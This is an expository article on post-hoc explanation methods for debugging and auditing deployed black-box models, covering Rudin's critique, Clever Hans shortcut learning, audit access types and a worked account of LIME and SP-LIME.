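# Post-hoc explanation for debugging and auditing models already in deployment

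## What it means to inspect a model after it has been deployed

Post-hoc explanation is a family of techniques for finding out what the outputs of a trained machine-learning model depend on, without changing the model. A machine-learning model is a function learned from examples. A developer collects cases with known answers, called labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, so even the developer may not know what it is. Once the model is deployed, or in use on real cases, the people who check it often had no part in building it and cannot replace it with something easier to understand.

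A hospital might buy a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into two classes, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Staff can submit any image and get back a score between 0 and 1, but they cannot retrain the classifier or see its weights and training images, which the vendor keeps private. If radiologists suspect that it misses patients with pneumonia, they can investigate only by submitting images and examining the scores.

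The hospital is invented, but its situation is ordinary. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and that most AI devices are in radiology. The paperwork does not always help a buyer much. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers the package inserts of approved Japanese products, found large gaps, among them missing breakdowns by demographic group and missing detail on how the makers had validated their products. (The reviewers read only the public inserts, so some vendors may disclose more elsewhere.)

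### Black boxes and explanations

A black box is a model whose workings an inspector cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, the usual technology for images, are black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, seems to be one only because of secrecy. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could follow the model if its owner published it.

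How much an inspector can learn about a black box depends on whether it is complicated or secret. You know which variables go into a complicated public model and can study its parts, but you may not even be able to query a simple secret one. Rudin also points out that outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a simple secret model, so a company that wants to keep its secret has a reason to make the model complicated. The hospital's classifier is both complicated and secret.

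The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which a developer builds under constraints that let people follow its own computation. Rudin's example is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant's lawyer could check the result by hand. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, object to dividing models into interpretable ones and black boxes, because as few as ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse and real applications often have hundreds. That seems right, and Rudin also describes a spectrum, but a neural network that reads X-rays is clearly at the black-box end of it.

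For models like that one, inspectors turn to post-hoc explanations. One common form is attribution, which gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. For an image, the parts are usually pixels, and software can draw their scores as a heatmap called a relevance map. If the classifier gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.92, it would be reassuring if the map were brightest over the lower left lung, but not if it were brightest over a corner of the film. Rudin objects that such maps show where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog.

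The other form that will matter a good deal is the surrogate model, a simple model that someone fits to imitate a black box, either near one input or overall. The hospital could make one as follows:

1. Send 5,000 X-rays to the classifier and record its outputs.
2. Describe each X-ray by a few features that people understand, such as the patient's age, the type of scanner and whether a radiologist sees a cloudy patch in the lung.
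3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts the *classifier's output* from those features. The true diagnosis plays no part here.
4. Read the tree.

Suppose the tree agrees with the classifier on 90% of new images. Rudin's first objection is that the tree then describes the classifier wrongly on the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which images those are. The second, more fundamental objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs almost perfectly while using different features. If the older patients in this hospital mostly go through one scanner, a tree that splits on age may imitate a classifier that responds to the scanner and has no information about age.

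Agreement in output is weaker than faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the original unnecessary. That is hard to dispute, but someone looking for a fault may need much less than complete faithfulness. An explanation can misrepresent most of the computation and still be useful if it identifies the one feature worth testing.

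### Clever Hans and spurious features

The kind of fault at issue takes its standard name from Clever Hans, a horse that a Mr. von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof, and some of the foremost experts on animal behaviour vouched for him at first (Beran, 2012, *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*). The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, which he reported in *Clever Hans* (1911). Hans tapped out the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time when the questioner stood in view and 6% of the time otherwise. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without meaning to when the taps reached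 the right number.

Pfungst's experiment with the blinders was an intervention test, which changes the suspected feature and measures how the output changes. Such tests are easy to do badly. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had peeked. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans got a little over half of the "unseen" questions right, which makes the visual cue look unnecessary.

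A model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gets right answers by relying on a spurious feature of the input, one that predicts the label in the available data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as typical spurious features, and explains that their link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) exposed a famous instance, a classifier that identified photographs of horses by a source tag on the image.

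Developers test their models before selling them, usually by splitting the labelled data at random, training on one part, and measuring accuracy on the rest. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that standard validation of this sort does not detect the problem, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the vendor collected 10,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Technicians used a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and that machine prints a small tag in the corner of the image. Pneumonia was more common among those patients, so the tag and the disease often appeared together. Suppose also that the model ignores the lungs and answers "pneumonia" whenever the tag is there.

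| Images | Pneumonia, tag | Pneumonia, no tag | No pneumonia, tag | No pneumonia, no tag | Tag rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's training set (8,000) | 3,600 | 400 | 400 | 3,600 | 7,200 (90%) |
| Vendor's test set (2,000) | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 1,800 (90%) |
| Buying hospital (2,000) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 (50%) |

A model that used the lungs to make its predictions and was right 90% of the time would get the same score on the vendor's test set as the model that relies on tags, so the test can't distinguish them. The random split does guard against a model that has merely memorised its training images, but it also preserves the link between tags and illness in the test set. At the buying hospital, technicians use the portable machine for sick and well patients alike, so the tag rule does no better than chance.

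*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer went with shape. At least three rules fit the original images (by shape, by number of white pixels, by position), and no test on images from the same source can tell them apart. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that passes such tests but fails elsewhere, and notes that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. This is also true of the tag, since a patient too ill to leave bed probably is more likely to have pneumonia. But the hospital bought the model to read the lungs, and it already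 knows which patients are in bed.

Something similar has happened with real X-rays. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's usual rate. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an intervention test by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs in the X-ray did not affect the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers.

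The hospital can sometimes catch the tag rule by measuring accuracy on its own patients. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, recommends that check before clinical use, with monitoring afterwards. In the bottom row of the table, the check reveals a problem because accuracy is only 50%, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the hospital instead saves its portable machine for the sickest patients, as the vendor's sources did, the product scores about 90% there too, and will continue to until somebody changes how the machine is used.

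Sorting the images by tag would reveal the fault even in the vendor's test set, because the rule is wrong on all 200 exceptions, the 100 pneumonia patients without a tag and the 100 other patients with one. But people only sort by features they have thought of. Explanation methods are supposed to help with this. A relevance map that is brightest in the corner of the film would give the radiologists a reason to think of the tag. How often that works when nobody has a suspicion beforehand is a question for experiments.

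### Debugging and auditing

Debugging means looking for the cause of a fault to fix it. Auditing means judging whether a model meets a standard, usually on behalf of someone other than its owner. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. One of its examples is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools every year for disparate impact, roughly whether the tool favours some demographic groups over others. An auditor can measure this and publish the result without knowing why the tool behaves as it does, so a developer who receives a bad result still has to find the cause.

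Developers normally do the debugging, and they may change anything, including the data, the training procedure and the weights. Auditors may change only the inputs they send. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Third-party auditors include regulators, journalists and non-profits.

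Some standards do concern causes. If a rule forbids a model to rely on a certain feature, the auditor has to find out what the outputs depend on, and so needs the same tools as the debugger. Biecek and Samek put both jobs in the same category. They argue that explanations for people who train, audit, debug or improve models have to be faithful and can be as technical as necessary, while explanations that justify a decision to a patient or a bank customer have to be simple. The hospital's radiologists need the technical kind when they wonder about missed pneumonias.

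The hospital has a debugger's aim, since it wants the misses to stop, but like an auditor it cannot change the model. It also depends on the vendor for information. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, which draws on interviews about medical AI, lists questions that potential users ask vendors: what data went into the product, how the vendor validated it, and which image areas the model relied on. It suggests that the vendor answer the last question with relevance maps or a similar explanation, in which case the buyer would be checking the product with evidence from its seller.

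A regulator is in a stronger position because it has legal powers. Data protection authorities in the European Union, for example, have broad authority to run compliance tests, though Cen and Alur note that they must follow strict principles of necessity and proportionality when they handle personal data. Journalists and academic researchers mostly have only the access available to outsiders, though the EU's Digital Services Act grants researchers special access to data and systems.

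### Three kinds of access

What any of these people can find out depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main types: query access, white-box access and outside-the-box access. It calls partial views of a model's internals grey-box access.

Query access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. Many authors call it black-box access, a phrase that describes the inspector's permissions rather than the model. The hospital has this kind of access. Its staff can run a labelled test set, erase the tag from an image and compare the two scores, or fit a surrogate. They cannot see any intermediate step or tell whether an output comes from the model itself or from a filter that the vendor has placed after it. They also cannot learn from queries what the developer intended or whether the developer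 followed good practice. Cen and Alur regard query access as the minimum that every auditor should have, while Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more.

White-box access means being able to read the model's weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input. A gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the output would shift if that pixel changed very slightly. An inspector who can only query the model has to alter the image patch by patch and resubmit it each time, but one with gradients can compute an attribution for the whole image at once. Casper and colleagues also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further, but a vendor could let an inspector read the model without letting them alter it. White-box access does not by itself include the training images or any record of how the developer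 chose them.

Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation and deployment records, but not the ability to run the model. With the vendor's training images, the hospital could count how often the tag appears with each diagnosis and reproduce the top row of the table. That would show that the tag was available as a shortcut, but not that the model uses it. Finding that out still requires running the model on X-rays with the tag erased.

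## The argument that inspectors cannot simply replace the black box

The case for giving inspectors post-hoc explanations rests on four premises:

1. Opaque models are in use, and the people who must check them often cannot replace them.
2. Testing outputs alone misses some faults.
3. Post-hoc explanations reveal some of the faults that such testing misses.
4. Somebody can act on what the explanations reveal.

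If all four premises are true, inspectors have good reason to use explanations alongside ordinary tests. But the argument requires every premise. If relevance maps never led anyone to a tag they hadn't already thought of, or if the vendor refused to change anything once the radiologists had found one, the maps would mostly waste the radiologists' time.

Premises 2 to 4 depend on evidence. The invented example of X-rays with tags shows that an accuracy test can miss a fault, but not how often real tests miss real faults. Only experiments can settle whether explanations do better. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, thinks audits need no explanations at all. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a well-known opponent of premise 1 and argues that most high-stakes black boxes shouldn't be in use.

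### Rudin's case for replacement

Rudin disputes a common defense of black boxes, calling it a myth that more interpretable models are generally less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a spreadsheet of ages, debts and numbers of arrests. On this kind of data, simple models often do about as well as deep neural networks once analysts have prepared the inputs properly.

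Some of the evidence comes from Rudin's own project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could spot errors in the data, correct them and train again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and one won a prize even though the organisers hadn't asked for any.

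The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use. The three-rule list that predicts arrest from age, sex and prior offences came from an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). CORELS minimizes the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a constant, λ, times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

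Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on those data. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors to achieve those rates. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the completed surveys will contain at least one error (about 73%, if each survey has exactly 130 entries and the errors are independent).

Similar error rates don't make the two models interchangeable for an inspector, though. Two models that are each wrong about a third of defendants could disagree about up to two thirds of them, if they were never wrong about the same person. A court could reasonably adopt the list in place of COMPAS, but an inspector couldn't use the list to find out why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score.

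Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why accurate simple models might exist. This set contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best achievable on a given dataset. Limited data often leave room for many such models. Random forests and neural networks, for example, work quite differently yet often score about the same. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model people can read. This is a reason to look for such a model but doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin admits that the search can take a lot of computation and expertise.

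Images are harder, and for them Rudin relies on networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network scores how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble its stored examples, then adds up the scores. Those comparisons are the computation itself, so nobody has to approximate it afterwards, and the networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes that researchers derived them from. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a later statement for the US Senate, Rudin accepts that vision, speech and language benefit from very complex models while tabular data do not. This doesn't mean accepting opaque models, since Rudin also recommends networks like the sparrow classifier for medical imaging.

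Besides objecting that explanations must be partly wrong, Rudin makes the more practical complaint that someone with a black box and an explanation has two models to troubleshoot. The radiologists would have to check their surrogate tree as well as the classifier. ProPublica's accusation that COMPAS depended on race also centred on a surrogate. Rudin would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Those names are probably better, but a summary can still give inspectors what they need. It could show the hospital that scores jump whenever there is a tag in the corner.

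Rudin proposes two possible mandates. The stricter one would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the black box was worth using. The Senate statement repeats the stricter rule for tabular data and would apply it at least to bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. It allows exceptions where the model is 100% accurate or people can easily check the result.

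### What the X-ray remark concedes

One of Rudin's examples fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Researchers noticed that their X-ray network was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment, not the patient. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", the problem would never have gone unnoticed.

Taken literally, that statement amounts to accepting premise 3 for at least one kind of fault. It is stronger than premise 3 requires, since "never" allows no exceptions for misleading maps or inattentive readers. It is also consistent with the complaint that relevance maps only show which parts of an image a network uses, because the location is enough to reveal the fault when the spurious feature is a printed word at the edge of the film.

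But Rudin makes this remark in passing, with no experiment to support it, and the researchers had noticed the problem. A printed word is also among the easiest spurious features to recognise on a map. If a network relied on the slightly higher contrast of one hospital's scanner, that contrast would be everywhere in the image and the map might look sensible. The remark shows that Rudin doesn't consider explanations useless for finding faults, but it is weak evidence about how often they find any.

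### Who can replace a model

The mandates are addressed to people with power over what gets built or sold. A legislature can ban a product, a developer can train a different one, and a hospital can let a contract lapse if a better product exists and someone has given its managers a reason to look for it. A radiologist, a patient or a journalist can do none of this. Even a regulator that can withdraw a product normally needs grounds to do so, and has to inspect the product to find them.

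Figures from British finance suggest that many models are used by people who didn't build them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, made up 17% of all uses. A third of uses were third-party implementations, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Third-party products are not necessarily opaque, and these numbers don't show how many firms could have switched to something simpler. The figures are also two years old, and the regulators scheduled another survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

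Some people work without black boxes. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, 18 of whom used inherently interpretable models. Nine of the 18 used only those models, and none of the nine used post-hoc explanations. The group is small, but it shows that replacement is a realistic option for people who choose their own models.

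For text and images, there may be no interpretable model to replace the black box. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) are useful sources on this point because they are critical of post-hoc explanation, which two of them have dismissed as "fool's gold". In *Justifiability and AI*, they praise interpretable models where people can build them, but consider them difficult to build for text and images. They also doubt that an equally good simple model always exists, particularly for large foundation models.

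Their alternative is to stop asking for explanations. They think people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and there are good moral reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms. Doctors trust paracetamol in much the same way, without fully knowing how it relieves pain. That seems right about trust, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because the radiologists are still trying to find out whether the classifier is reliable. It can look reliable while following the tag rule, and if premise 2 is true, they won't always be able to find out by testing its outputs.

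Premise 1 is therefore well supported for commercial products that process images or text, and for anyone who has no say in what their institution buys. It is weaker for a risk score that a vendor computes from a short table of facts, because the obstacles to replacing it are commercial and legal, and Rudin's mandates could remove many of them.

### What the defenders defend

Only some of the published defences of post-hoc explanation are about inspection, and Biecek and Samek's is one of them. They call the technical kind of explanation RED XAI and the simple, justifying kind BLUE XAI (XAI is short for explainable AI), after the teams that attack and defend computer systems in security exercises. They reply to Rudin that her criticism applies to the BLUE kind, where a company can use a plausible story to hide a bad model.

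This reply overlooks that Rudin names troubleshooting as one of the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable model, and that the complaint about having two models to troubleshoot is clearly about debugging. Biecek and Samek's stronger point is that an interpretable model can still be wrong or biased. Someone still has to look for its faults, and explanation methods can help with that too. Biecek and Samek expect developers to do most of this work during training, but they also allow for a "power user" who has only the finished model. An expert working for the hospital fits that description.

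Proponents of a more philosophical defence respond to what they call the rationalization objection, which is that a surrogate that computes something different from the model, and sometimes disagrees with it, rationalizes the output without providing real understanding. They reply that scientists often gain understanding from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they exerted no forces on one another. They do, and the van der Waals equation adds terms for those forces. But the simpler law is close enough under many conditions, and it lets a student see which quantities matter there. A straight-line approximation to a neural network around one input might be useful in the same way.

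An explanation can be partly wrong and still be useful, but that doesn't make any particular explanation a good one. Physicists know where the gas law is inaccurate because they have measured real gases. Inspectors likewise need to test their surrogate against the model to tell a helpful simplification from a mistake.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes testing central to its defence. It concerns science, where researchers use models to learn about natural phenomena. In Oh's main example, Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Attributions for the best model pointed more to alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than to beta cells, which are central to traditional accounts of the disease. The analysis also led the researchers to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and nearby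 fat cells, which was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes.

That finding would stand even if the attributions had misrepresented the network, because the researchers checked it against the tissue. An inspector, however, needs the attributions to be accurate, because the network itself is under investigation. Oh also limits the argument to open and accessible models, which excludes the hospital's proprietary classifier. An inspector can still treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it. The test is often easy, since erasing a tag and resubmitting the image takes much less work than measuring more pancreases.

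*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations for doctors who use AI on individual patients. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw relevance maps as well as the black box's output were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the output, and they were better at following its correct predictions and overruling its wrong ones. The paper adds that human experts also give biased and overconfident explanations of their own judgments, and that medicine relies on them anyway.

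A radiologist who overrules a bad prediction helps one patient but may never learn what is wrong with the classifier. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations cannot reliably reveal when a model relies on spurious correlations. So these defenders are more pessimistic on premise 3 than Rudin is in her remark about the word "portable".

### Whether the two sides disagree

Rudin's main claim is about what people should build, and the argument for inspection is about models already built, so one can accept both. The hospital could lobby for the mandates, refuse to renew its contract and still want to know this week whether the classifier bases its predictions on the lungs. Replacing the classifier also wouldn't identify the patients with pneumonia whom it missed last year, or explain what they had in common.

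The stricter mandate might even depend on inspection. Suppose the vendor's classifier scores 90% by relying on tags in the images, and an interpretable rival that uses the lungs scores 86% on the same images. The rival is the better product, but because it scores lower, the mandate wouldn't apply until somebody discovered the classifier's reliance on tags. Rudin could reasonably reply that an interpretable model trained on the vendor's images would probably learn to use the tags too, and everyone could see that it had. That works for a developer or regulator who has the training images, but the hospital doesn't have them.

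People disagree about whether explanations keep black boxes in use longer. If a law requires only an explanation, a vendor can supply one and change nothing else. Rudin makes this complaint about European data protection rules, and notes that it isn't clear whether the explanation has to be accurate. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* describes the commercial incentives. Companies have invested heavily in black boxes, interpretable models are hard to make, and many people believe that black boxes perform better, so sellers have a reason to market post-hoc explanations as a substitute for interpretability.

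The worry is plausible, though neither work measures how many buyers would otherwise have chosen an interpretable model. For some products, no such model may have been available. Explanations can also put buyers off, since a relevance map that is brightest on a metal token gives a hospital a reason to cancel. Much probably depends on who makes the explanation. A vendor who picks a few reassuring maps for a brochure helps keep the product on the market, while an outside expert who searches thousands of maps for problems may help get it withdrawn. Forbidding vendors from using maps selectively wouldn't require giving up outside review.

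### Who uses explanations in practice

In the best-known early study of how organisations use explanations, the users mostly worked for the model's owner. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Engineers were the most common users, and they mainly wanted to check what a model had learned before its release. Of the eight deployments the paper describes in detail, five were for machine-learning engineers and the other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Attribution was by far the most popular technique. The paper also describes the audits that financial firms must carry out on every model they deploy, but the firms' own risk and legal teams conduct them.

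Use seems to have grown since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, finds that practitioners have been adopting responsible-AI toolkits since 2023, often to audit products and services. They also adapt explanations from LIME and SHAP to their stakeholders' needs. Both are popular attribution methods that need only query access. All 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) had used methods that alter the input and record the change in output, but only four said that their explanation methods achieved what they wanted.

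Some industries hardly use explanation methods. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations about their article recommendation systems. No organisation explicitly reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one interviewee guessed that the engineers there "probably use everything". Debugging was mostly manual. Engineers would pick a few users, look at their recommendations and try to work out why the system had made them. One interviewee doubted that any method could catch everything that might go wrong, but would have welcomed one that did. Another, whose organisation didn't personalise its recommendations, thought the simpler design had made explanations less necessary, which is a small example of Rudin's point.

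These studies mostly cover people who build models or work alongside those who do. Such people could often choose a different model, so their habits are weak evidence about the inspectors in premise 1. In Kareem and colleagues' interviews, the closest case to the hospital is a news organisation that bought its recommender off the shelf. Its data scientist said that problems with data and infrastructure made it "a little bit hard to debug the system".

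## LIME: explaining a model by querying it

LIME needs only query access, so people can usually apply it to a model they bought off the shelf. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, whose name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "local" because it explains one output at a time, and "model-agnostic" because it works on any kind of model. LIME fits a new surrogate for each image, and that surrogate only has to be accurate for altered copies of the image, whereas the hospital's surrogate tree had to imitate the classifier on every X-ray.

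### How the method works

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "wolf". LIME explains the score in five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels. Any altered copy then corresponds to a list of ones and zeros, z′, with a 1 for each patch that is present and a 0 for each patch that a plain colour covers. The original is all ones. For text, the components are words, and a 0 means that the word is missing.
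2. Make many altered copies by covering random sets of patches.
3. Send each copy z to the classifier and record its score, f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x: πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The number σ, called the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g(z′) to the recorded scores, with at most K coefficients that are not zero. Show the user the patches with the largest coefficients.

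The classifier may use features that nobody could interpret, but the explanation mentions only patches or words. In general form, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For the linear version, L is a weighted squared error, summed over the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

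Ω is zero if g has K coefficients or fewer and infinite if it has more, so K is a hard limit. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the chosen components' coefficients by ordinary least squares.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that LIME's image software by default makes 1,000 altered copies of each image, with a 50% chance of altering each patch. Explaining 50 X-rays would therefore take 50,000 queries, which could be expensive if the hospital's vendor charges per query.

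### Snow and a tree

Suppose the photograph has only two patches, snow and a tree, which gives four possible copies. For simplicity, all four get the same weight. One classifier responds to snow alone: f = 0.1 + 0.7 × snow. Another responds only when both patches are present: f = 0.1 + 0.8 × snow × tree.

| Visible patches | Snow classifier | LIME's fit to it | Snow-and-tree classifier | LIME's fit to it |
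|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and tree | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Snow | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With equal weights, a patch's coefficient is the average score when the patch is visible minus the average score when it isn't. For the snow classifier, that gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for snow and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for the tree, which is right. For the snow-and-tree classifier, snow gets (0.9 + 0.1)/2 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the tree gets 0.4 by the same calculation. A reader would naturally conclude that each patch adds 0.4 on its own, but neither has any effect without the other.

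A third classifier, f = 0.1 + 0.4 × snow + 0.4 × tree, would get the same two coefficients. To tell it from the second, an inspector can cover the tree in the original photograph and query the model again. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 if the classifier needs both patches, and to 0.5 if it adds their separate contributions. LIME helps the inspector choose which patches to test here, but finding out how they work together requires the intervention test.

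The dilution gets worse as a cue spreads over more patches. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that when a model needs all of a shape and the shape touches p patches, each patch gets a coefficient of roughly 1/2^(p−1) times the whole effect, even if one of them contains only a sliver of the shape. If the tag on the hospital's X-rays straddled four patches and raised the classifier's output by 0.8, each patch would get about 0.1, and the tag might not be listed among the top patches.

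Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important words they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME consistently found over 90% of those words. People rarely need help understanding such simple models, but a method that failed this test would be hard to trust on larger models.

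### Choosing which explanations to read

Each explanation covers one input, and nobody has time to read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME ("submodular pick"), which selects a small set of varied explanations for a person to review.

It starts from a table W with a row for each input and a column for each component. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute size of component j's coefficient in the explanation of input i. For text, the importance of a word is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so a word scores highly if it matters in many explanations. The coverage of a set of explanations V is the total importance of every word that appears in at least one of them:

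c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, over the words j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V.

SP-LIME selects at most B explanations, with the aim of maximizing their coverage. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage most. This greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

In an invented example, an inspector has time for two of four explanations, and every word in them has a coefficient of 1. The first two both consist of "Posting" and "Host", the third of "Posting" and "God", and the fourth of "church" and "faith". The importance of "Posting" is √3, or about 1.73, that of "Host" is √2, or about 1.41, and the other words have 1 each. The greedy rule picks the first explanation, which covers a total importance of 3.15. The second would then add nothing, the third would add 1 and the fourth would add 2, so the inspector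 reads the first and the fourth.

This makes good use of a reader's time, but it has two drawbacks for the hospital. It favours components that appear in many explanations, so a tag found on one X-ray in 500 would probably not appear in the selection. It also doesn't yet work for images. The word "Posting" is the same component in every document, but the twelfth patch of one X-ray is unrelated to the twelfth patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by features such as colour, but leave this for future work.

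### A newsgroup classifier that read the headers

The paper's most convincing example is a fault that was not planted. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers and have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

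Ribeiro and colleagues say that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this flaw. They also cite an earlier experiment in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these data without noticing anything seriously wrong. This is fairly good evidence for premise 3, that explanations reveal some faults that testing outputs misses. The flaw was easier to spot in an explanation because the suspicious features were words, which anyone can recognise as irrelevant once they are listed.

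To measure how much the misleading words hurt the classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. They compared the original classifier with one trained on posts from which they had removed many of those words by hand. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% to 88.6%), so the usual accuracy test would have favored it, but it was less accurate on the web pages (57.3% to 69.0%).

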